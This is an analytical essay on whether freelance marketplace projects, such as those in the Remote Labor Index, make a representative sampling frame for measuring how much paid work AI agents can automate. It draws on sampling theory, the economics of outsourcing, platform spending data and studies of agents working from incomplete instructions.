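# Are freelance marketplace projects a sound sampling frame for AI automation benchmarks?

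## What a sampling frame is, and why AI benchmarks use freelance projects

A sampling frame is the list or source from which a researcher draws a sample, such as an electoral roll for an opinion poll or a register of businesses for a wage survey. An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and its sampling frame is the source of those tasks. Several benchmarks of how much paid work AI can do take their tasks from online freelance marketplaces, mainly Upwork, a website where clients post jobs and freelancers compete for them.

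The best-known benchmark based on freelance projects is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, released in October 2025. It contains 240 projects that human professionals had already finished, from game development to architecture (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to work through multi-step tasks, receive the same instructions and files as the professionals did. SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI published earlier that year, covers only software, with more than 1,400 Upwork jobs that paid about $1 million in total. Upwork's own researchers created UpBench, in which experienced freelancers grade AI attempts at jobs from the site.

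RLI's main score is the automation rate, the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's result at least as good as the professional's. At release the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects in 240. By July 2026 the top score was 15.8%, for Anthropic's model Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By November the top score was 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also lists 17.9% for the previous version and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

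Some of the climb probably reflects more generous test conditions. Fable 5 had up to $150 to spend on each project in July, up from the original cap of $30, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard. Still, 41% is much harder to dismiss than 2.5%, so it now matters much more which projects the percentage is based on.

### Restaurant receipts and the national diet

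Suppose a health ministry wants to know what a country eats, but its only records are restaurant receipts. The *target population* is whatever the claim is about, here every meal that residents eat in a year. The *sampling frame* is the set of records the sample is drawn from, here the receipts. *Coverage* is the share of the target population that the frame contains. If people eat one meal in five at restaurants, and every restaurant keeps its receipts, coverage is 20%. A meal's *inclusion probability* is the chance that it ends up in the sample. This might be one in ten thousand for a restaurant dinner, but it is zero for a meal cooked at home, however many receipts the ministry reads.

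If the ministry draws receipts at random from a complete archive, it knows those probabilities and can use textbook formulas to calculate how far off its estimate for restaurant meals could be. If it instead asks restaurants for receipts and takes whatever they send, it has a *non-probability sample*. Nobody knows the inclusion probabilities, and the formulas don't apply without further assumptions about which restaurants answered and why.

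If chips came with 30% of restaurant meals and 5% of meals at home, the true national figure would be 10% (a fifth of 30 plus four-fifths of 5), but the receipts would give 30%. Adding a million receipts would only make that 30% more precise. If people cooked at home exactly what they order when they go out, the receipts would give the right figure whether they covered 20% of meals or 2%. Low coverage biases the estimate only when the missing part differs from the rest in what the survey measures, and you can't tell from the receipts whether it does.

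The share of work AI can do also depends on whether work is measured in projects, hours or pay. RLI's automation rate counts every project once, whether the human's work cost $200 (the median) or more than $10,000. Manus automated 2.5% of projects, but those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the money.

In these terms, RLI is a non-probability sample. Mazeika and colleagues collected most of the projects by advertising on Upwork for freelancers and buying examples of their past work. A project could enter this way only if the person who did the work saw the advertisement, answered it, and was both willing and authorized to hand over the files, and nobody can quantify the chance of that.

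### What a freelance project offers a benchmark builder

The builders still had good reasons to use a marketplace. Most earlier tests of AI agents measured particular skills, such as fixing software bugs or browsing the web, and Mazeika and colleagues argue that high scores on those tests are a poor guide to how far AI can replace human labor. They wanted complete projects that someone had paid for. In a public explanation of the choice, Scale AI wrote that freelance work gives "the clearest possible view" of what agents can do on their own, because each project comes with "a clear brief, price, and deliverable".

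One project that the Center for AI Safety has made public shows why that combination is useful. A client has an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone and wants to see the same ring with a marquise cut. The brief asks for an updated 3D model and photorealistic images in rose and yellow gold. The input files are a reference photo and a table of specifications. A human professional has already made the ring.

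The brief gives the agent the same instructions the freelancer had. The input files make the task self-contained, so the agent doesn't need to phone anyone or know the history of the client's business. The price lets scorers convert successes into dollars. The human's ring sets the standard, which is very useful when the work is hard to specify. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists and found that a design could satisfy them and still fall short of professional standards. Evaluators now compare the two results instead and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's. Scale AI described an early agent that ignored the photo in the ring project and sent back two new rings that didn't match each other. Fable 5's attempt in July 2026 was far better, but the Center for AI Safety still called it unprofessional because the prongs holding the stone were crude.

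Marketplaces are also convenient for collecting data. Freelancers often still have the files from old jobs and may be free to sell them; the RLI team paid an average of $41 for each set. An employee who tried to sell an employer's pricing model would probably face legal trouble. Upwork also has a list of 64 categories of work, which the team used to plan its collection after finding that O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, fitted remote freelance projects less well. Upwork's list is a sensible choice for organizing freelance projects, but it means that the benchmark's coverage figure, 23 categories out of 64, describes only coverage of Upwork's categories. A kind of work that nobody sells on Upwork doesn't show up as a gap.

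These features make a freelance project easy to measure, but they don't show that it resembles other work. Some suggest the opposite, since plenty of paid work has no written brief, no separate price and no definite end. Scale AI nonetheless describes the projects as "a true distribution of complete, self-contained, economically valuable tasks", a claim about representativeness that these features don't support.

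### One score, three claims

People use an RLI score to support at least three claims, each with its own target population. The *platform claim* is about what share of freelance marketplace projects AI can do. The *remote-work claim* is about all work that people can do at a computer away from the client or employer, most of which is never listed on a marketplace. The *economy claim* is about all paid work, or "jobs" in general.

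Some writers keep to the platform claim. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, wrote of AI's growing ability to automate "online freelance projects", and the headline of The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* stays at the same level. (Both reported 16.1% for Fable 5, slightly above the Center for AI Safety's current figure.)

Even this claim needs an argument, because the 240 purchased samples may not represent Upwork as a whole. The median RLI project took its human maker 11.5 hours and the mean was 28.9, and Mazeika and colleagues report that these times match a random sample of Upwork jobs. The match is evidence that the projects aren't trivial. But it supports applying RLI's automation rate to Upwork only if a project's length is related to whether AI can complete it, and the Center for AI Safety's July update suggests that the two have very little to do with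 each other. When the Center sorted the projects by how long they had taken a person, the models' success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. The models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes.

The benchmark's name implies the remote-work claim, and its builders make it repeatedly. The original paper concludes in a caption that "most economically valuable remote work currently remains far beyond their capabilities". The Center for AI Safety wrote in July that the rising score "directly captures how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing". United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* says that AI agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks".

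Mazeika and colleagues note that RLI leaves out work that involves dealing with the client, such as tutoring, and work that takes a team, such as project management, so an AI with a perfect score "may still underperform humans on types of work that we do not evaluate". Scale Labs also concedes that the index "does not represent the entire digital economy". These caveats are hard to reconcile with the RLI paper's description of the benchmark as "a highly representative and challenging sample of remote knowledge work". The paper supports this description by comparing RLI with freelance work on Upwork in completion times and mix of categories. That comparison can help show whether RLI represents work on Upwork, but the claim about remote work needs a comparison with remote work as a whole, including the very large part that salaried employees do.

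Scale AI makes the broadest claim. It opens its announcement by asking "Can AI actually automate jobs?" and answers that "the fear of imminent, widespread automation is not supported by the data". A job usually consists of several continuing duties, and widespread automation would have to affect many people who have never sold a project online, so this is the economy claim or close to it. Zircher (2026) makes the same claim in the title *AI Still Can't Do Most Real Jobs*.

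The claim can broaden like this without anyone being careless or dishonest. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, a short and otherwise neutral description by a research group that tracks AI progress, first says that the benchmark measures how well agents complete "remote freelance projects", then says that it measures how well they perform "remote work". Dropping "freelance" changes the target population from a marketplace to a large part of the labor market.

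The 2.5% result in 2025 was reassuring if taken as evidence that AI could not do most jobs. By the same reasoning, 41.3% would be evidence that AI can now do about two-fifths of them. Both conclusions require the further assumption that work outside the sample is about as hard for AI as work inside it.

### From all paid work to 240 projects

That premise can fail in several places, because a benchmark's projects are what remains of all paid work after several selections. Only some paid work can be done remotely. Organizations buy some of that remote work from outsiders and have their own staff do the rest. Clients buy only part of the outside work on a platform, and only a few of the platform projects pass a benchmark's filters.

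RLI includes some architecture projects, and architecture shows what kinds of paid work this sampling frame leaves out. Checking concrete on a building site is excluded because nobody can do it remotely. An architect on a developer's payroll who draws floor plans could work from anywhere, but the developer isn't buying those plans from an outsider. A family that commissions an extension from a local practice is buying from an outsider, but it found the practice through a neighbor, so no platform has a record of the sale. Another client hires an architect through Upwork but wants a video call every few days to discuss the options, and a benchmark that excludes client interaction has to leave that project out. The remaining projects resemble one that the Center for AI Safety shows on its website, in which the client provides a scanned plan, site photos and measurements, and asks for a tidy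 floor plan, furniture layouts and images of a redesigned bathroom.

The stages are only roughly nested. Upwork lists some work that isn't remote, such as local photography, and a minority of RLI's projects came from outside the platform. The builders found those projects online and contacted the people who had made them. Coverage still shrinks quickly from stage to stage, because the shares multiply. Suppose half of all paid work could be remote, a fifth of that went to outsiders, a twentieth of that went through platforms, and two-fifths of that passed the filters (these numbers are invented too). The projects eligible for the benchmark would then represent 0.2% of paid work.

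As with the receipts, a small share distorts the score only if the work that drops out is easier or harder for AI than the work that stays, and the direction can differ from stage to stage. Losing the site visit removes something that a software agent cannot do at all, so a score for remote work will be higher than a score for all work. The last stage can have the opposite effect. RLI left out back-end development, the programming behind a website that users never see, because evaluators could not easily judge it on the web-based system they use for comparing results. Writing code is one of the things current models do best, so that exclusion probably lowers the score.

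## Which work reaches freelance platforms

Most paid work drops out at the first stage because it has to be done in a particular place. The usual estimate of what remains comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), which classified nearly 1,000 US occupations by whether people could do them entirely from home. It found that 37% of US jobs could be done this way. These jobs pay better than average, so they account for 46% of wages, assuming that people in every occupation work the same hours.

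Dingel and Neiman classified occupations using O\*NET, which surveys workers about the conditions of their jobs and the activities that matter in them. They picked 15 answers, any one of which would rule out working from home. An occupation failed if, for example, most of its workers were outdoors every day, the average worker used email less than once a month, or dealing directly with the public was very important. They counted all other occupations as possible to do from home, then added up the jobs and wages using 2018 employment data.

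Dingel and Neiman describe their estimate of the share of jobs that can be done at home as an upper bound, since many things can make home working difficult without ruling it out. Their method classifies 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which made sense in the spring of 2020. If it had classified teachers as unable to, the total would have been about six points lower. The method also oddly includes couriers and childcare workers but excludes travel agents. Still, the total looks reasonable. When Dingel and Neiman judged the occupations by hand, they got slightly fewer home-based jobs, and a survey they cite found 35% of US respondents working entirely from home in May 2020. The first version of their paper gave 34%, as Koepp (2020) reported in *New Study*. They later revised it to 37%, but the difference matters little here.

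A bigger difficulty is that the estimate counts whole jobs, while a benchmark tests pieces of work. A head chef's job doesn't count as one that can be done from home, but the chef may spend a morning each week on menus, orders and rotas, which someone could do remotely. The 37% excludes those hours, yet it includes all the hours of managers and teachers, much of whose work doesn't produce a file to hand over. The figure also applies only to the United States. By the same method, fewer than 25% of jobs in Mexico and Turkey could be done from home, compared with more than 40% in Sweden and the UK.

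For the claim about the whole economy, though, even a rough figure for home-based jobs' share of wages matters a lot. If AI agents could do 41.3% of the work in home-based jobs by value, matching RLI's top score, and none of the work in other jobs, they could do 19% of all paid work by value (41.3% of 46%). Quoting 41% as a share of all work would then more than double the true figure. This calculation also assumes that Upwork projects resemble the rest of remote work, which they may not.

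### Why firms buy some work and keep the rest

A firm that needs remote work can give it to its own staff or buy it from someone else. The economic theory of how firms choose starts from *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), in which Ronald Coase asked why firms have employees at all if markets are so good at organizing production. A manager could, in principle, hire a different contractor for every task.

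Coase answered that using the market has costs. For each exchange, a buyer has to find out who is available and at what price, negotiate, and conclude a contract. Employment replaces many of these contracts with one, under which the employee agrees to follow instructions within limits. But directing employees also has costs, which rise as the firm grows. So a firm keeps taking on work until the next piece would cost as much to organize inside as to buy.

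A platform can lead companies to outsource more work by reducing the staff time needed to hire a freelancer. In a hypothetical example, a company needs a brochure translated. An employee could do it for $400, including supervision. A freelancer would charge $300, but finding, briefing and paying the freelancer would use $150 of staff time, so the company keeps the work in-house. If a platform cuts that $150 to $50, the freelancer becomes the cheaper option and the company outsources the translation. Rewording an email stays in-house either way, because writing the brief would take longer than doing the job.

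Platforms do much less about the problem Oliver Williamson emphasized, which is that some work requires investments that are valuable only within one relationship. A bookkeeper who spends six months learning a company's unusual billing system has knowledge that no other client will pay for, and the company can't replace the bookkeeper without paying for another six months of learning. Each side can use this to demand better terms whenever the contract comes up for renewal. A freelancer who foresees this may not bother to learn the system, and a careful company won't want to depend on someone who could leave at short notice. Long-term employment gives both of them some protection.

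The theory of incomplete contracts gives another reason to keep work in-house. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that no contract can cover everything that might happen, so it matters who gets to decide in the cases it leaves out. Their model concerns the ownership of assets, but a similar point applies to labor. An employer can change an employee's instructions partway through a job, while a client with a fixed-price contract has to renegotiate. If the client and freelancer disagree about whether the delivered work is good enough, they also have a dispute about payment.

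Together these arguments imply that firms will outsource work that they can specify in advance, separate from their other work, and inspect on delivery. In *Platform Sourcing*, Corporaal and Lehdonvirta (2017) draw much the same conclusion from the management literature, finding that online outsourcing suits established kinds of work with "clearly defined deliverables" that clients can easily split off and evaluate.

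That is also a fair description of a good benchmark item. If the theory is right, freelance projects suit benchmarks because clients have already filtered out most of the unsuitable work. AI agents probably score higher on these projects than they would on remote work in general, since a complete brief helps an agent at least as much as it helps a freelancer. The theory doesn't guarantee this, however. Clients don't post very easy tasks such as rewording an email, which current models do very well. Firms also hire freelancers for skills that nobody on their staff has, and that work could be harder than average. Sampling from freelance platforms therefore misses some very easy work as well as some work that is closely entangled with the rest of a firm's work, and the theory doesn't establish which loss is larger.

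### How large companies use platforms

Corporaal and Lehdonvirta studied seven Fortune 500 companies and two other multinationals, all of which buy work through online freelancing platforms. They conducted 24 interviews with managers and collected documents from the companies and from a leading platform. The platform helped choose the companies and introduced the researchers to them, so the sample probably excludes its most dissatisfied customers.

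The managers mostly liked what they got. Hiring took two to four days on a platform but could take six to eight weeks through a staffing agency. A manager at a healthcare company that the study calls Foxtrot said agencies typically added 25–30% in overhead. These delays and fees are examples of what Coase called the costs of using the market, and platforms had reduced them a lot. The manager also said that specifying a project up front might take slightly longer on a platform, but that faster delivery made up for it.

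The exceptions fit the prediction well. Managers still preferred an agency for work that had to be done on site, required somebody full-time for a sustained period, or was hard to specify and evaluate. Foxtrot had built a triage tool for hiring managers, with questions about whether the work could be remote and whether it was hourly or had deliverables and milestones. Samsung, the one company that agreed to be named, told the teams in its pilot to stick to small, low-risk engagements lasting two days to two weeks.

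This is an imperfect test because agencies and platforms are both outside suppliers, and the managers were mainly choosing between them. Their preferences show which outsourced work goes to platforms but are weaker evidence of what firms keep for employees. The best evidence on that comes from a content-marketing manager called Bruce in the study. He thought replacing employees with freelancers was a "horrible idea" and advised working out what the core team is really good at and would never outsource, then using freelancers to relieve its bottlenecks. With researchers and writers from a platform, his own team went from 50 articles a year to 1,500.

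The study also contains a case that doesn't fit. A technology company that the study calls Golf used a platform to staff round-the-clock customer support for one of its mobile services, with 150 freelancers in ten teams around the world. These were standing teams, one of which recorded a Christmas song together, and the manager gave people a month's notice and a bonus when she ended their contracts. Customer support made up 95% of what Golf bought through the platform. This is continuing work with no final deliverable, and by the theory it ought to have stayed inside. (Golf had previously sent it to overseas call centers, so perhaps the company had already decided that it wasn't core.)

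Nine early adopters can't show how common any of this is. The Gig Economy Data Hub describes a broader survey of 673 senior decision-makers at firms with more than $100 million in revenue, conducted in late 2019 and early 2020. Nearly half expected to use digital talent platforms more, but few had made platform freelancers part of their business strategy. All respondents knew of at least one such platform, so the survey probably overstates how much large firms in general use these platforms.

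A slide in Upwork's *Investor Day* (2025) describes a large drug company that spent over $1 billion a year on contingent labor, meaning people it didn't employ permanently. Only $50 million of that was in the contract types Upwork then offered directly. The rest went to agency staff, outsourcing and workers formally employed by another company. Upwork put its own share of the customer's spending at about 20%, which must refer to the $50 million, so roughly $10 million went through Upwork. That is about 1% of the company's spending on contingent labor, and the calculation excludes permanent staff entirely. Upwork chose the example to show investors how much room it had to grow, so it may be extreme. But it suggests that most of the work a large firm sends outside doesn't go through a freelance marketplace.

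### What clients post and pay for

The best public record of what clients ask for is the Online Labour Index, which researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute launched in 2016. It first counted new projects on five large English-language platforms, including Upwork and Fiverr, and added six Spanish- and Russian-language ones in 2020. *How the Online Labour Index is constructed* (Kässi, 2016) explains that a platform had to handle the matching, payment and delivery of the work digitally, which ruled out services such as Uber.

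Stephany, Kässi and colleagues (2021) report in *Online Labour Index 2020* that software development and technology accounted for 43% of projects by 2021. Clients in the leading client countries posted very similar mixes of work, even though those countries have quite different economies. Stephany and colleagues inferred that most of the demand came from the same industry everywhere, information technology in a broad sense, though they saw signs that this might be changing. If they were right about the concentration, the index mostly recorded what tech companies buy, and a hospital or an insurer might want quite different work from freelancers.

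Large clients already wanted different kinds of work. Among the enterprises buying through the leading platform that Corporaal and Lehdonvirta examined, writing and translation was the largest category, with 28% of projects, followed by administrative and customer support with 25%. Software made up only 14%. Individual companies' purchases were even more concentrated. Design made up 81% of one company's purchases, and data science made up 65% of Samsung's. The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, since they are four years apart and cover different clients, but they make it hard to name one "platform mix" that a benchmark should match.

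The index counted every posting equally, whether or not the client hired anyone, so a $50 logo had the same weight as a year of programming. It stopped in September 2024, when the researchers lost the access they needed to collect the data. The Online Labour Observatory's *Decoding the Online Labour Index (2016–2024)* judges the demand figures reasonably comparable over time, especially from 2021, but treats the figures on workers as only a proof of concept. That casts doubt on one of the best-known findings, that India's share of freelancers rose from 25% in 2017 to 33% in 2021. The Observatory warns that such shifts probably reflect changes in how the data were collected.

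The geographic distribution of freelancers looks different when measured by money. Upwork measures its size by gross services volume (GSV), the total that clients spend through it, including fees. According to Upwork's *Annual Shareholder Report 2025*, US clients accounted for about 71% of GSV in 2025. US freelancers accounted for only 25%, which was still the largest share of any country, followed by India and the Philippines. About three-quarters of the spending therefore paid for work by people outside the United States.

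The typical client is small. Upwork's 785,000 active clients at the end of 2025 had spent an average of $5,129 each over the year, roughly a month's pay for a full-time American employee. The number of active clients had fallen to 763,000 by the end of June 2026 (Upwork, 2026).

Upwork told investors in November 2025 that 90% of GSV came from work worth more than $1,000. The median project in RLI cost $200, and the mean was $600. At least half of RLI's projects therefore come from a price range that accounts for no more than a tenth of Upwork's GSV. The comparison is loose, because Upwork doesn't define what counts as one piece of work, and a single contract can cover several projects of the kind that RLI bought. Small jobs may well make up most of the contracts on the site. But this mismatch is a serious problem for anyone who wants to read RLI's automation rate as a share of what clients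 spend.

Fixed-price contracts usually have a defined result, so they convert easily into benchmark items. Under an hourly contract, the client buys time and can change the instructions from week to week, as an employer would, so there may never be a single finished product to compare with an AI's. Upwork's headline figures don't separate the two kinds of spending. If most of the money goes through hourly contracts, benchmarks of finished projects leave out most of the platform's work by value.

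Surveys of freelancing can make this market look much bigger than it is. Upwork (2026), in its annual survey of 2,400 skilled US knowledge workers, found that 38% freelance, up from 28% a year earlier. A change in who answered or how they understood the question seems more likely than a real increase, because a ten-point rise in one year would be extraordinary and Upwork's own client numbers were falling at the time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which asks about people's main jobs, counted 11.9 million independent contractors in July 2023, or 7.4% of employment. That count doesn't measure platform work either, since it includes builders, real estate agents and many others who find customers without a freelance platform.

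### Three cents in every hundred dollars

Upwork (2026) told investors that clients spent $914 million through its platform in the third quarter of 2026, about $3.7 billion a year if multiplied by four. This ignores the dips in demand that Stephany and colleagues found in summer and around Christmas, but the total for 2025 was $4.0 billion, so the estimate should be close. Spending was down about 10% from $1,018 million in the same quarter of 2025, and clients' growing use of AI may be part of the reason.

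By comparison, US employers have paid more than $12 trillion a year in wages and salaries since 2024, according to the national accounts. Upwork's global turnover is about 0.03% of that, though the percentage changes somewhat depending on what each figure includes.

| Upwork spending | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All clients, $3.7 billion | All US wages, $12 trillion | 0.03% |
| US clients only, $2.6 billion | All US wages, $12 trillion | 0.02% |
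| US clients only, $2.6 billion | US wages in jobs that people could do from home, $5.5 trillion | 0.05% |
| US freelancers only, $0.9 billion | All US wages, $12 trillion | 0.008% |

None of these is an exact measure of coverage, because the two sides count different things. When a client in Ohio pays a designer in Manila, the money is in Upwork's total but isn't a US wage. If the designer lives in Ohio too, the national accounts generally treat the income as self-employment income, which is also separate from wages. GSV includes fees and even the tokens that freelancers buy in order to bid for jobs. It also includes some workers on ordinary payrolls, through Upwork's services for large companies. (The company's published fee rates imply that about $3.65 billion of the $4.03 billion in 2025 went through the marketplace itself.)

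Wages also differ between countries, so a dollar spent on Upwork may well buy more hours of work than a dollar of US payroll, which would make coverage higher when measured in hours. But even if each dollar bought five times as many hours, the share would be only 0.15%. Adding Upwork's competitors wouldn't raise the share much either. If they handled ten times as much work as Upwork, which is surely an overestimate, the whole industry would still come to about a third of 1% of US wages.

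Low coverage doesn't make an estimate wrong by itself. If a statistician listed one in every 3,300 paid hours in the US economy, chosen at random, the list would cover 0.03% of paid work, the same share as Upwork. It would still be an excellent sampling frame, because randomly chosen hours would closely resemble the rest.

Upwork differs from the statistician's list because clients decide what goes on it, for the reasons that Coase and Williamson described. The small share matters less directly. If a frame covered 90% of all work, the missing tenth could shift the overall figure by at most ten percentage points. When the frame covers 0.03%, the overall figure depends almost entirely on work that nobody has sampled. A benchmark builder then needs a good argument that work outside the frame is like the work inside it.

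### Contracts that resemble jobs

Freelance platforms carry more substantial work than the image of the $50 logo suggests. Upwork says that more than 300 enterprise companies use it, and that returning clients account for over 85% of its gross services volume. Its modest growth is also in larger contracts. The number of contracts worth $100,000 or more rose by 7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and average spending per contract reached a record. At $50 an hour, $100,000 pays for 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. A freelancer with that much time can learn the client's systems and get to know the people there.

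Some platform work therefore has features that, according to the theory, should keep it inside a firm. Golf's support teams were already an example in 2017. Bruce's team had moved in the same direction. He kept a "bench" of trusted freelancers and preferred them to strangers from the open market. A client and a freelancer who have worked together for three years have probably solved many of the problems that would otherwise favor hiring an employee. If long relationships account for much of the spending on Upwork, work there may be closer overall to ordinary remote work than the platform's reputation for one-off gigs suggests.

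It is hard to say how much closer. Upwork reported the growth in $100,000 contracts but not their number, so a 7% rise could mean seven more contracts or several hundred. Client retention doesn't establish that the work is continuing, since a client who buys a new logo every spring also counts as retained. Business Plus, Upwork's plan for growing companies, has expanded very quickly but still accounts for only 8% of GSV.

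The job-like contracts would also be awkward to include in a benchmark. Golf's freelancers answered customers around the clock for as long as the company needed them. A single reply would be a very small test, and the team never delivered a finished product that an evaluator could compare with an AI's.

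## How platform projects differ from work inside firms

A benchmark could have the right mix of occupations and still give misleading results. If the projects that freelance programmers sell are easier for AI than the work employed programmers do, adding more programmers to the sample won't correct the bias. The useful comparison is between freelancers and employees with the same job title.

Suppose a museum hires a freelance programmer through a platform to turn five years of visitor numbers into an interactive chart for its website. The museum sends a spreadsheet, a logo and a page of instructions. The freelancer spends 11 hours on the chart, collects the fee and has no further involvement with the museum.

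A programmer at an insurance company maintains the software that calculates premiums. In one week, the programmer fixes an error affecting customers in one region, reviews two colleagues' code, attends a meeting about a new database, answers a few dozen messages and writes a status report. When the payment system stops working on Thursday night, the programmer gets up to restart it.

In 2025, AI agents could already do work like the museum's chart. Mazeika and colleagues use a simple web visualization by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their example of a successful RLI project. The insurance programmer's week is harder to score because most of it isn't project work.

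### What the brief leaves out

A brief in RLI is probably more complete than the one the freelancer originally received. The professional who did the work supplied the brief and input files afterwards, and Mazeika and colleagues followed up when anything was missing. For example, if a museum forgot to say whether school groups counted as visitors and the freelancer emailed to ask, the answer could now be in the brief. The researchers also told the agents not to ask questions, which is only a small handicap when the instructions already contain the answers.

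The insurance programmer's instructions might be a message that the northern premiums look wrong again. The programmer knows what happened last time and can ask the sender what "wrong" means.

Two experiments show how much such gaps can matter by removing information while keeping the task the same. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting file permissions and transcribing audio, and wrote seven versions of each. One version contained everything the agent needed. Each of the others left the goal, the context or the constraints (the rules about what the agent may do) ambiguous or missing. In a sales-report task, for example, the full version identified the authoritative source of data, while an ambiguous version only mentioned the available sources. They tested five models in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and context,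 for 20,160 runs in all.

Agents that asked for clarification got no reply. To estimate how much replies would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its score with that agent's average score on the complete version.

| Information given to the agent | Success rate | Estimated rate if someone had answered its questions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | – |
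| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Removing the goal from the instructions lowered success by 64 percentage points, and answers to the agents' questions would have recovered about 24 of those points. Answers would have recovered less in the other conditions, partly because the agents rarely asked questions. In three of the four harnesses, they asked in only about one in ten runs with incomplete instructions.

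*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether coding agents do better when they can ask a user for missing details. It used 500 real requests for software changes from GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. Agents received either the full request, a summary without important details, or the summary plus a simulated user who knew the missing details. Making the agents question this user raised their success rate by up to 74% compared with the summary alone. With this questioning, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-request score, while the weakest model reached 54%. Unless explicitly told to ask, the models mostly guessed.

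Training can partly fix that habit. *CLEAT* (2026) presents a method for teaching agents when to ask for clarification, and reports that its agent did so on 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test.

A complete brief should therefore make AI score higher on platform projects than on in-firm work, but the advantage will be much smaller if the insurance company's agent asks questions. The 64-point drop doesn't estimate the gap between Upwork and an office, because both experiments removed information on purpose, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues found more error messages and code snippets in naturally vague requests than in their own summaries.

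### Five years in the same code

Even a carefully written request to the insurance programmer would omit things that everyone on the team knows. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from a randomized trial by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who contribute to open-source projects, whose code is public. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code.

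The programmers listed 246 real tasks that needed doing, which took two hours on average. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, but it increased their working time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After finishing, they still thought AI had reduced their working time by 20%.

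Screen recordings and interviews suggest some reasons. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they often had to make major changes to its code. One said the AI behaved like a new contributor and made edits in the wrong place. Another described a line that had to stay because of an unusual compatibility issue with older versions, which the model had no information about. AI slowed people down more on the kinds of task they knew best. It was more useful on unfamiliar tasks, and one programmer thought it had saved him three hours on a tool he had never used. Becker and colleagues call this evidence moderate because the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subsets of tasks.

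In an earlier trial that they cite, programmers with AI were instead 56% faster at building a basic web server from scratch. Like the museum's chart, that task is self-contained and has no history to learn. The people and the AI tools also differed between the two trials, so comparing 56% faster with 19% slower can't isolate the effect of context.

The METR trial also measured people working with AI, whereas RLI measures AI working alone. The trial used open-source projects rather than company work, although a ten-year-old program with strict reviewers has a lot in common with the insurer's premium software. Its tasks were smaller than the programmers' usual work, and perhaps better defined, which may have helped the AI or the experts.

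The 19% figure is now out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers' working time. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced working time by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by an estimated 4% for the new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

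METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. A growing number of programmers didn't want to do half their work without AI, especially now that the study paid $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing. Although METR used real work rather than artificial tests, its sample still depended on what AI could do.

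One result in the follow-up fits poorly with the idea that unwritten knowledge was the main obstacle. The new recruits had a smaller estimated time saving, even though their projects included smaller and less mature ones, where there should be less history to know. The intervals overlap so much that this difference may be noise.

In a separate survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median estimate was that AI made people three times as fast (METR, 2026). Their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. This may be because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building an unnecessary dashboard. The original trial is a good reason to distrust such estimates, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. But it would be surprising if experienced programmers were still slower with AI.

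Newer models can also recover more of the missing context themselves. In the experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the requests when it had asked which files needed changing, and 38% when it hadn't. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 67% and 61%. The models chose when to ask, so the requests in each group may differ in difficulty. An agent can find the right file by searching the code, but this won't help it recover context that was never written down, such as an agreement two people made over lunch.

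Companies can write down more of this knowledge. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes a plugin that gives a coding assistant a firm's institutional knowledge. Users reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week, or 6.5% of a 40-hour week. The need for unwritten knowledge probably still makes work inside firms harder for AI than platform projects, but by less than the 2025 trial suggests.

### Colleagues and meetings

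The museum's freelancer can finish the chart alone, but the insurance programmer has to involve other people to change how the company calculates premiums, and occupational surveys suggest that this is normal. According to O\*NET's *Software Developers*, 71% of developers say working in a group or team is extremely important in their job, and 35% are in constant contact with others. According to O\*NET's *Graphic Designers*, 67% of designers say the same about teamwork, and 55% are in contact with others most of the time. These figures describe whole occupations and don't separate employees from freelancers, who also talk to clients.

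In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked software developers at Microsoft how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities over their last five working days. Communication and meetings took about 12% of the time, slightly more than the 11% spent writing code for new features. Debugging took 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing code 5%. The remaining activities included customer support, security checks and mentoring.

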